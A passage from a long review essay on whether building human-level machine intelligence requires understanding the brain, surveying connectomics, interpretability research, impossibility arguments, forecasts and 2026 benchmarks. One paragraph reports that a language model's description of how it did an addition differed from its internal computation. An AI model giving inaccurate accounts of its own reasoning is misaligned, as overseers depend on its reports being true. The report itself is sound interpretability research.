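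*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* links the twin to the wiring and reports that neurons with similar responses to natural videos are more likely to be connected. Earlier studies had found this among neighbouring cells, and the new data extend it across layers and visual areas. The rule is short and people can check it, but it has at least two possible explanations. Connections might make neurons respond alike, or neurons that often fired together might have become connected.

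The twin also learned some anatomy that was absent from its training. It describes each neuron's preferences with 512 numbers. Wang and colleagues used these numbers to guess which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to, and were right 68% of the time (25% by chance). When they guessed which of 11 cell types a neuron was, they were right 32% of the time (9% by chance). This suggests that the numbers reflect real differences between neurons, although most guesses about cell type were wrong.

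A model that people can't interpret can still help them explain the brain if they use it to find simpler rules and then test those rules in animals. The twin covers only parts of the visual system in mice passively watching a screen, so it can't show how a mouse decides what to do when it meets a cat.

### A short recipe for a complicated brain

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists may be looking for the wrong kind of description. The code for a network that learns to recognise objects can fit in less than 100 lines, and students can learn how it works in a course. But the trained network contains millions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and nobody can say in detail how they distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think brains may be similar, and that the rules for building and training a brain may be much easier to understand than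 the finished brain.

They explain why with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instruction books. Each extra rule helps a little, and there is always more to learn. They expect everyday knowledge to be more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle would let someone work out all these facts, so the brain has to store them.

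Their proposal is to describe the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and to accept that nobody can summarise the experience. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) matches the same ingredients to questions about the brain:

| Ingredient | In a network that recognises pictures | In a brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Which units can connect to which | The structure that exists before learning |
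| Objective | Give fewer wrong labels | Whatever a region's neurons are getting better at |
| Learning rule | How to change each weight after an error | How synapses change with experience |
| Training data | About a million labelled photographs | A lifetime of experience |

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) proposes guessing a circuit's objective, calculating how its synapses would change if the guess were right, and comparing this with how they really change. The paper describes a close match as "complete understanding" of the circuit, and the hope is to extend the method to the whole brain.

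This would be a great achievement, but it would leave a lot unexplained. Two Go programs with the same code can end up with different weights if they start from different random numbers, and may then play different moves in the same position. We can't explain why one of them played a particular move from the code alone. Similarly, a doctor treating someone who has lost her speech after a stroke needs to know what the damaged cells were doing. The doctor might be able to use the learning rule to help predict how well she will recover, but not to work out what she has lost.

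Lillicrap and Kording may also be too pessimistic about descriptions between the recipe and the full list of weights. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, but Lillicrap and Kording think brains are different because atoms are interchangeable and neurons are not. Each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. That is a good reason to doubt that a few numbers could describe everything a person knows. But someone can understand how a library stores and finds books without having read them. Similarly, we can understand how Hopfield's network stores and recalls memories without knowing which memories it holds.

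### How much can the genome specify?

The size of the genome gives another reason to think that the recipe is short. Human DNA, counting one copy of each chromosome, has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A list of the brain's connections would be some 600,000 times as long. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

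Genes therefore can't specify each of a person's connections. They must encode general rules, such as which types of cell tend to connect, while chance and experience determine the rest. Lillicrap and Kording also note that much of the genome is repetitive, and that people have only about 20,000 genes. They think most of these genes contain no information specific to the brain.

This is strong evidence that the inherited part of the recipe is limited in length, but not that anyone could understand it. A computer program of 750 megabytes would be far too long for one person to master, especially if nobody had written it to be readable. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, even if many do the same job in other organs. Lillicrap and Kording also admit that nobody knows how much information the rest of the DNA contributes.

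A short recipe can also have consequences that are hard to work out, as Rule 30 does. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. The same genome produces a liver and a brain, so biologists have to understand both what the genes contain and how cells, chemicals and electrical activity guide development. And the genome doesn't include anything a person learns after birth, so it limits the complexity of a newborn's brain much more than that of an adult's.

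### Networks in which researchers can see every weight

Artificial networks are a good test of these ideas because researchers have full access to them. If researchers still can't explain one, measuring every synapse in a brain is unlikely to be enough to explain the brain. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording thought that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim to understand GPT-2, an early language model, well. Researchers have made considerable progress since then, though mostly in explaining particular behaviours.

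In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, published a study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a network that was easier to interpret to imitate parts of the model, and traced how its units affected one another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, units related to Texas became active first and then helped to produce the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas units with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

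To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of units to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to compute its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. A system's verbal explanation of how it did something can therefore be wrong.

These explanations are the kind that Lillicrap and Kording found missing, because they describe steps in the computation without listing the weights. But the method gave satisfying results for only a minority of the questions the researchers tried, and analysing even a short question could take hours. The readable network also did not reproduce some of what the original did, and it might sometimes reach the same answer through different steps.

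Another approach is to make networks that are easier to understand. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had few connections. They could then find compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. However, these models needed far more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same level of ability. Neuroscientists also can't retrain a person's brain to make it easier to understand. Around the same time, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular practical problems.

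Progress in understanding artificial networks supports the optimists' view that people can find meaningful steps inside a very complicated system, though it also shows that the work is slow even with perfect access. Brains are much harder to measure, but Lillicrap and Kording suggest that brains might be easier to understand in some respects. For example, they may divide more cleanly into parts with separate jobs. Noise could help too, because a brain that works despite random failures at its synapses can't depend on the exact behaviour of each one.

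## Does building human-level machine intelligence require understanding the brain?

Engineers built today's language models without an explanation of the brain, and they still can't fully explain the models. Human-level machine intelligence would match human performance across intellectual tasks, by whatever internal process. Writers disagree about whether engineers could build it without first understanding the brain. Some think it is impossible because no computer could do what a brain does. Others think engineers could build it, but only after someone has explained how brains produce intelligence. Still others think engineers could build it without that explanation.

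People in all three camps can agree that the brain is extremely hard to understand, but they draw different conclusions from that difficulty. If human-level machines are impossible, no progress in neuroscience will help. If building them requires an explanation of the brain, they can't be built until we have one. If engineers don't need that explanation, the brain could remain mysterious long after machines match people.

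### Is the brain beyond any computer?

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and has unlimited memory. It can compute anything an ordinary digital computer can, so a limit on Turing machines would apply to ordinary computers too.

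Nicolelis told the journalist Kathleen Miles that the brain came from a long series of random evolutionary events that nobody could repeat, and that people can't reverse engineer something they didn't build. But copying a thing doesn't require repeating its history. Nobody designed the ring of neurons that tracks a fly's heading, yet researchers worked out what it does and programmers can reproduce it.

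Nicolelis also points out that some mathematical functions are not computable. Turing proved, for example, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Nicolelis is right that nothing in Turing's mathematics guarantees that a computer can simulate everything in nature. But to show that the brain is beyond computers, he would need to find something that people can do and no program can. People don't seem able to solve Turing's problem for every program either. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742 whether such a number exists, so they don't know whether the program would stop.

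According to a review by Pacífico and Dantas (2023), Nicolelis and Cicurel's book treats the brain as partly digital and partly analogue. The analogue part is the electromagnetic fields that neurons produce, which the book describes as non-computable. A computer can't store a smoothly varying field exactly, because that could take infinitely many digits. But engineers simulate electromagnetic fields when they design aerials, using as many digits as the job needs. The brain is also noisy. If noise regularly shifts a voltage by a hundredth of its range, the brain can't reliably use differences much finer than that, and 7 bits are enough to record 128 levels.

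If the brain is chaotic, a simulation would drift away from the brain it copied, but it could still behave like a brain, just as a weather model that drifts away from the real weather still produces realistic weather. Nicolelis compares the brain to the weather and the stock market, and says that nobody can predict what he will search for online tomorrow. His friends can't predict it either, but that doesn't make them less intelligent, and a machine could also be intelligent without being able to predict any particular person.

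*Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (Danaylov, 2015) reports that the two men offer 23 scientific predictions that could show their theory to be false. Nicolelis gave Miles a prediction that is easier to check, that text composed by a computer would have "no subtleties, no metaphors" and no irony. Language models now write ironic poems full of metaphors on request. Because his prediction was about the text, these poems count against it even if a model doesn't mean what it writes. He also said that a computer always gives the same answer to the same situation, but language models usually choose among likely words partly at random.

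These failures count against using the book's theory of the brain to predict what machines will never do, though they don't refute the theory itself. Nicolelis makes such a prediction in The Mind of the Universe, where he says that no "singularity", or takeoff in machine intelligence beyond human control, is coming.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain obeys the ordinary laws of physics. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that human-level machine intelligence is impossible anyway, because nobody can model the brain well enough. In simplified form, their argument is:

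1. Human-level machine intelligence needs technology at least as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

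By "impossible" they mean that mathematics rules out human-level machine intelligence, not only that today's technology falls short, as it does for a nuclear fusion power station. They compare the idea to a perpetual motion machine. They think engineers will never build a machine that matches even a crow's general intelligence.

They also use "complex system" in a stronger sense than Rust does, to mean a system that no mathematical model can predict reliably enough for use in technology. This makes it nearly true by definition that nobody can model such systems, so the claim that the brain is one of them needs much more evidence.

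They give two main reasons why such systems are hard to model. The first is that averages mislead. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives about the same average as rolling 6,000 dice once, so either experiment describes the die well, but an average over thousands of lives doesn't tell you how one life will go. The second is that the past matters. In snakes and ladders, a player's chances depend only on the counter's current square, but a remark in a conversation may depend on something said an hour ago.

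Both are difficulties for simple statistical models, but the second is less of a problem for a modern language model, which can use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, wrote a detailed reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024). He distinguishes two meanings of the claim that we "cannot" model complex systems. It could mean that nobody currently knows how, or that no method could ever exist. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith claim the second but give evidence only for the first.

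Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. He did so by assuming that such a program existed and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the known kinds of model and argue that each one fails. They say a new kind would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as concluding that no such advance will come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also notes that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

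Rapaport's reply shows that the impossibility is unproven, not that anyone will find the missing mathematics. But engineers may not need it, because an emulated brain might behave like a person without predicting what any actual person will do. As Rapaport says, human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

### Is copying the brain the only route?

The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that engineers would have to emulate the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which can mean getting the same results by any method. One pupil might multiply 25 by 12 by adding 250 and 50, and another by tripling 100, since four 25s make 100 and 12 is three fours. Both get 300, but neither emulates the other because their methods differ.

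Landgrebe and Smith define human-level machine intelligence partly by how well a machine copes with problems in the world. That definition doesn't mention what happens inside the machine, so they need a separate reason to rule out methods that don't rely on understanding the brain. One reason they gave was that it would be "impossible to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" a network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. Developers have since trained networks on trillions of words, without having to measure neurons, and these networks can respond sensibly in a very wide range of conversations.

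The networks still make mistakes, but Rapaport notes that a person may also miss a pun or respond badly in an emergency. For self-driving cars, he thinks the number of serious accidents matters more than the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which Landgrebe and Smith want. A car that crashes less often than human drivers do would be an improvement even if nobody could prove that it was safe.

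He adds that a perfect model might be a handicap. Knowing the position of every atom of gas would only distract a balloonist, and people would never act if they tried to take everything into account.

Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon, and that no ladder can be long enough. The comparison is fair, though pointing out that there may be other ways to build machine intelligence is much easier than building it. In 2024, Rapaport didn't think that language models alone would be enough. He thought they lacked real abilities to remember, reason and plan, and he hoped that engineers would combine them with older methods in which programmers write down rules and facts.

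### Can anyone prove that learning from people is too hard?

In the same year, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offered the kind of proof that Rapaport found missing. According to its abstract, the paper proves that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, which means that the time needed would grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing would be enough.

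They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that chooses a human-like behaviour for a new situation s slightly more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. If 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. The margin over chance, ε(n), can shrink as n, the size of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

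The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle that most experts think nobody can solve quickly. The solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program labels every string correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to decide which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast way to learn from examples, the solver could give her the labelled strings and test whatever program she found on new ones. If it did better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If she found no program that did, a perfect one probably doesn't exist. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

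Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The strings in the puzzle need not resemble anything people do, so Dr. Ingenia's method might work well on human behaviour and still be no help with the puzzle. The proof works only if her method can learn from any examples that an efficient program could generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that.

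Human behaviour is far more orderly than the worst examples a program could generate. People playing chess almost always make legal moves, which rules out most of the squares where they could put a piece. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the proof were sound, it would show that learning to recognise those pictures is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

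A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and if the examples include their written working, learning becomes easier. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key that the examples leave out, nobody could learn to predict the encrypted message, but that isn't an interesting failure of machine learning.

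Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and the question is still open. Ramaswamy's proof about finding the smallest circuit also concerns the worst case and leaves a similar question open. Some writers have nevertheless treated the intractability result as settled. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) states it as a fact about systems that behave like people "under all circumstances". A machine could match people's performance without behaving like them in every case, since it wouldn't need to copy their mistakes.

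### Hawkins and the case for studying the brain first

Jeff Hawkins co-founded the handheld computer maker Palm and later Numenta, which studies the brain. He argues in *On Intelligence* (2004) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the way to build intelligent machines is to learn how the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, works and then use the same principles.

Hawkins proposes that the neocortex consists of roughly 150,000 similar columns of cells, each of which learns models of objects. Someone who touches a coffee cup with one finger feels an edge here and a curve there. He thinks a column stores each of these sensations together with its location on the cup, in what he calls a reference frame. Many columns, each with its own partial information, then "vote" on what the object is. He thinks that truly intelligent machines will need to learn continuously, learn by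 moving, use many models of each thing and store knowledge in reference frames.

Hawkins thinks engineers need only a working understanding of one part of the brain. This is a much more realistic goal than explaining the whole brain. He expects engineers to leave out most of what the older parts do, including emotions.

Studying the brain first would make the most sense if human-level intelligence depended on a property of brains that engineers were unlikely to find anywhere else. Continuous learning is a plausible candidate. A person who learns Spanish doesn't forget how to ride a bicycle, but an artificial network trained on a new task can lose much of its skill at an old one. Developers therefore usually train a language model and then leave its weights fixed while people use it. If some jobs require learning for months without forgetting, and only brains show how to do that, then progress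 in neuroscience could determine how soon machines reach human-level intelligence.

But both parts of that argument need evidence. A model that can't change its weights can still keep notes and read them later, which may be enough for many jobs. Engineers might also find a way to prevent forgetting without relying on knowledge of the brain.

Artificial intelligence owes a lot to neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a network of such units that learned by changing the strength of its connections. The simple cells of the visual cortex inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 network, which in turn inspired the convolutional networks that learned to recognise the photographs in ImageNet. These networks look for the same small features, such as edges, everywhere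 in a picture. DeepMind's Atari-playing programs improved by replaying stored experiences. Similarly, patterns of activity from an animal's recent experience recur in its hippocampus while it rests.

In each case, engineers borrowed a rough idea long before anyone could explain the brain. Chirimuuta doubts that the simple cell exists as a category in nature, but engineers still found it useful. Other important ideas owed little to neuroscience. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to change each weight after an error, came mainly from mathematics and engineering, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. The transformer, the design behind most language models, came from work on machine translation. This history suggests that studying the brain can help engineers, but it doesn't show that they have to explain the brain first.

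### A complicated circuit with a simple job

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people have confused understanding the brain with building brain-inspired AGI, which he considers much easier. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that a circuit can do something simple even if nobody can follow how it works.

He gives the example of an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s. A computer generated random designs on a programmable chip, kept those that did best at telling two musical tones apart, and combined and altered them over thousands of generations. The final circuit did the job with just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. Some gates had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit stopped working properly without them. It also behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. The circuit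 apparently relied on small physical effects that an engineer would try to eliminate.

A physicist might need years to explain that circuit in full, but a programmer could write a replacement in minutes. One tone vibrated ten times as fast as the other, so the program would only have to count vibrations.

Byrnes thinks the brain is similar. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that is useful, then write their own code to do it. His main example is the circuit that drives a lobster's stomach. He calls its mechanism "horrifically complicated", but its function is to produce a rhythm, which he says he could do with one line of code. He probably exaggerates the mystery, since biologists can explain the basic rhythm, but that doesn't weaken his point. A crab's rhythm has to survive changes in temperature, which a programmer can ignore.

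In Marr's terms, Byrnes thinks engineers need to know what problem a circuit solves and some procedure for solving it, but not necessarily the brain's procedure or its physical parts. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm, because people know roughly what they want from human intelligence, such as conversation and invention. In the worm, any detail of a neuron might be an accident or might help the animal survive a situation that arises once in five generations.

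This works well for a rhythm, but it is less clear whether it works for abilities nobody can define, such as understanding jokes. Byrnes answers, much as Lillicrap and Kording propose, that researchers need to understand how the neocortex learns, not everything it has learned. His answer depends on his belief that the neocortex uses much the same learning method throughout, which neuroscientists still dispute.

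Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain many of our instincts. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would keep it because it helped slightly more often than it hurt, but nobody could explain simply what it was for. He doesn't think engineers need to understand such instincts to build an intelligent machine, though he thinks understanding them would help engineers build one with good motives.

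He admits that his confidence about the neocortex is partly a gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists who know more than he does expect it to take centuries to understand the brain. He thinks they may be right about the task they have in mind, which is finding out every calculation the brain does and how its cells carry them out.

### Birds and planes

Flying machines are the best-known precedent for matching an ability of living things without explaining how they do it. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic in the late nineteenth century who says that birds flap their wings, steer in ways nobody understands and soar for long distances without visible effort. All of this was true, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903.

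Kokotajlo thinks the important variable for powered flight was engines' power-to-weight ratio. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines from the period. The ratio improved over the years, and powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had expected this before he saw the full data, although he had already looked up the Wrights' engine. The data are incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures are too low because they include the weight of a whole locomotive.

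Kokotajlo suggests that the equivalent variables for AI are the size of a network and how long it trains. In his view, more power makes a design problem easier because more designs will work, including some clumsy ones, so engineers need less insight to find one. He doesn't claim that every bad design will work if someone makes it bigger.

He also argues that the brain would look complicated even if a simple design could match it. Suppose a very simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be just as capable. There are still good reasons why evolution would not have produced it. A brain that size would use far more energy and make birth more dangerous. A longer childhood would give the animal more experience to learn from, but would also leave it vulnerable to predators for longer. Evolution could test small improvements on millions of animals for millions of generations, so the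 design did not need to be easy to understand. And a clever animal with no instincts might not reproduce.

Kokotajlo argues that the brain's mysteries are very weak evidence that human-level machines are far away. He accepts that a mysterious property can matter, but only if such a machine needs it and engineers are unlikely to find it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training.

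Kokotajlo uses learning from few examples to show what a good argument would look like. People learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do. That alone proves little, since planes use much more energy than birds and still fly. But someone could add that a machine that runs a company or designs new chips has few examples to learn from and must avoid making many expensive mistakes. They could then argue that decades of research haven't taught machines to learn from few examples, and that larger networks won't solve the problem either. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but isn't convinced that its premises are true.

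Flight is only one case, and he chose it knowing how it turned out. He calls it weak evidence himself and would like someone to survey other attempts to match what living things do. Some of these support him, such as the production of ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Chemists were doing this on an industrial scale by 1913, decades before anyone knew the structure of the enzyme that bacteria use for it. Other attempts don't support him, since no engineer has made a machine that can build copies of itself from simple chemicals, as bacteria do.

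Engine power alone wasn't enough for flight. Samuel Langley's 1903 aircraft had an engine with more than three times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, but it fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and worked out how to steer. Kokotajlo would say that this work determined who flew first, though engines determined roughly when. But it also gave the Wrights a working understanding of flight, even though they didn't fully understand birds. Engineers may similarly need to understand a good deal about learning and reasoning before they can build human-level machines, whether or not they understand the brain.

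Human-level intelligence is also harder to recognize than flight. Everyone could see whether a plane had left the ground, but a machine may be far ahead of people in some abilities and far behind in others.

### What AI systems could do in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are a better test of these arguments than any that existed when the arguments were made. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them, while the best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models. The model scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed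 to manage its context. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model had reached human-level general intelligence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

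The systems also fail in important ways. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

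These results make it harder to believe that machines must emulate the brain to be good at a wide range of intellectual work. They don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because nobody has yet shown a machine that matches people at everything. The tests also mostly involve work on a computer, and none requires a machine to build a nest or find food in an unfamiliar wood, as a crow can.

The strong form of Hawkins's view has also become harder to defend. Language models learned to write, program and solve mathematical problems without moving through the world or, as far as anyone knows, having anything like the cortical columns he describes. He could still be right that some of their remaining failures come from a lack of continuous learning, or that a robot would need reference frames to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. To support this, someone would have to show that the failures persist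 in larger systems with better training, and that adding the missing property removes them.

Learning from few examples is a mixed case. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models received roughly a hundred thousand times as much. They are still good at many tasks, as Kokotajlo's comparison with planes would suggest. But most of those tasks have plenty of written examples, and some important work doesn't, as the rejected research projects show.

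### Performance and human cognition

A machine can match or beat people at a task without reproducing the processes by which people think. For example, most people find 7 × 8 harder than 2 × 3, and sometimes answer 54 for 7 × 8. A pocket calculator does both equally easily and is better than people at multiplication, but a psychologist could not explain why people answer 54 by studying how the calculator works.

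Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur, a model described in *Nature* in 2025, to predict what people do, including their mistakes. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in words, with more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people, and trained a Llama 3.1 model to predict each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far. For example, if an experiment asked people to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, Centaur would estimate how likely each person was to switch after a loss.

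In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well in some modified experiments, such as a version of a familiar task with flying carpets instead of spaceships. After training, the model's internal activity predicted people's brain activity in scanners better than before, although the training included no brain data.

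Critics doubt that Centaur thinks as people do. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of a thousandth of a second, which no person could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, at Zhejiang University, changed the instructions so that the correct response was always to choose the letter J. Centaur often kept predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions, so it may have relied partly on patterns in those choices without understanding the task.

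Even without these failures, good predictions wouldn't show that Centaur reaches its answers as people do. A researcher quoted by Radboud University compares AI models of cognition to tide tables, which sailors used long before anyone knew what caused the tides. The tables predicted high water well without including anything about the Moon's gravity.

Centaur could still help psychologists find explanations, much as the digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex helped researchers find simpler rules. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way for an experiment in which people chose between two products after reading experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and an existing model didn't, and used these to write a better model that people could understand.

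Centaur is also meant to predict human behavior rather than match human performance. If people keep playing a slot machine that rarely pays out, Centaur has to predict that they will, while a machine built to win should switch to another one.

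## How should the brain's difficulty count in forecasts of machine intelligence?

Forecasters were arguing about the brain's difficulty well before today's language models. In October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published the essay "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by about 2045. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and later founded the brain institute where Christof Koch works, and Greaves is a computer scientist.

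### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's forecast relied on exponential progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers would not be enough, because intelligent machines also need software. They argued that writing this software on Kurzweil's schedule would require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress in understanding every facet of the human ..." (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*).

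Allen and Greaves didn't expect this acceleration. Breakthroughs in brain science come irregularly, and they thought a "complexity brake" slows the work in between, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In an extract quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where they say evolution and the environment have refined each circuit individually. They thought understanding the brain's structure was getting harder as researchers learned more.

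Allen also considered ways to build intelligent machines without understanding the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible sources of the software in his argument: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, and the creation of something equivalent from scratch. He thought none of them likely to succeed by 2045. On the third, he said that artificial intelligence research was far from its goal, was not improving exponentially, and faced a complexity brake of its own. AI Impacts objects that research can be slow and far from its goal and may still reach it by a given date. Allen did not measure how far the research had to go or how fast it was progressing, and he would have needed both measurements to rule that out.

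*Kurzweil responds* (2011) argues mainly that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that a compressed copy would take about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that concerning the brain. He thought the cortex and the cerebellum are large because they repeat a basic module an enormous number of times.

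The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument a year earlier, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He compared it to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that this limits how complicated Microsoft Word can be. A growing brain gains information at each step of its development, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the complexity of the adult brain.

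Myers is right about the adult brain. But an engineer who wants a machine that learns may need only something like the starting recipe, as Lillicrap and Kording later suggested, and can leave the rest to training.

Allen and Greaves have so far been mostly right about brain science. Brain mapping sped up, from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to a whole fly brain in 2024, but explanations have come more slowly, and Henry Markram's ten-year forecast failed. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep growing fast, but wrong that reverse-engineering the brain would supply much of the software. The systems that now write programs and solve mathematical problems were built from scratch, the option Allen dismissed most quickly.

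So a complexity brake on neuroscience, even a strong one, did not slow artificial intelligence much. Allen's conclusion could still be right, because he said human-level machines would not arrive by 2045, which is still 19 years away.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Later forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computation intelligence requires, which doesn't require explaining how the brain works. Joe Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough estimate of this kind in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He measured computation in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

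Carlsmith compares estimating the computing needed for human-level performance to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in town is made of steel. A builder who works out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel might become confident that 100,000 are enough, but still wouldn't know the minimum, since a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, we can learn from the brain that a certain amount of computing is enough, but not that so much is necessary.

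His preferred method adds up the computing needed to imitate the signals between cells. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his own summary, gives the steps:

1. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second.
3. Modelling the effect of one spike at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.
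4. The total is therefore between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

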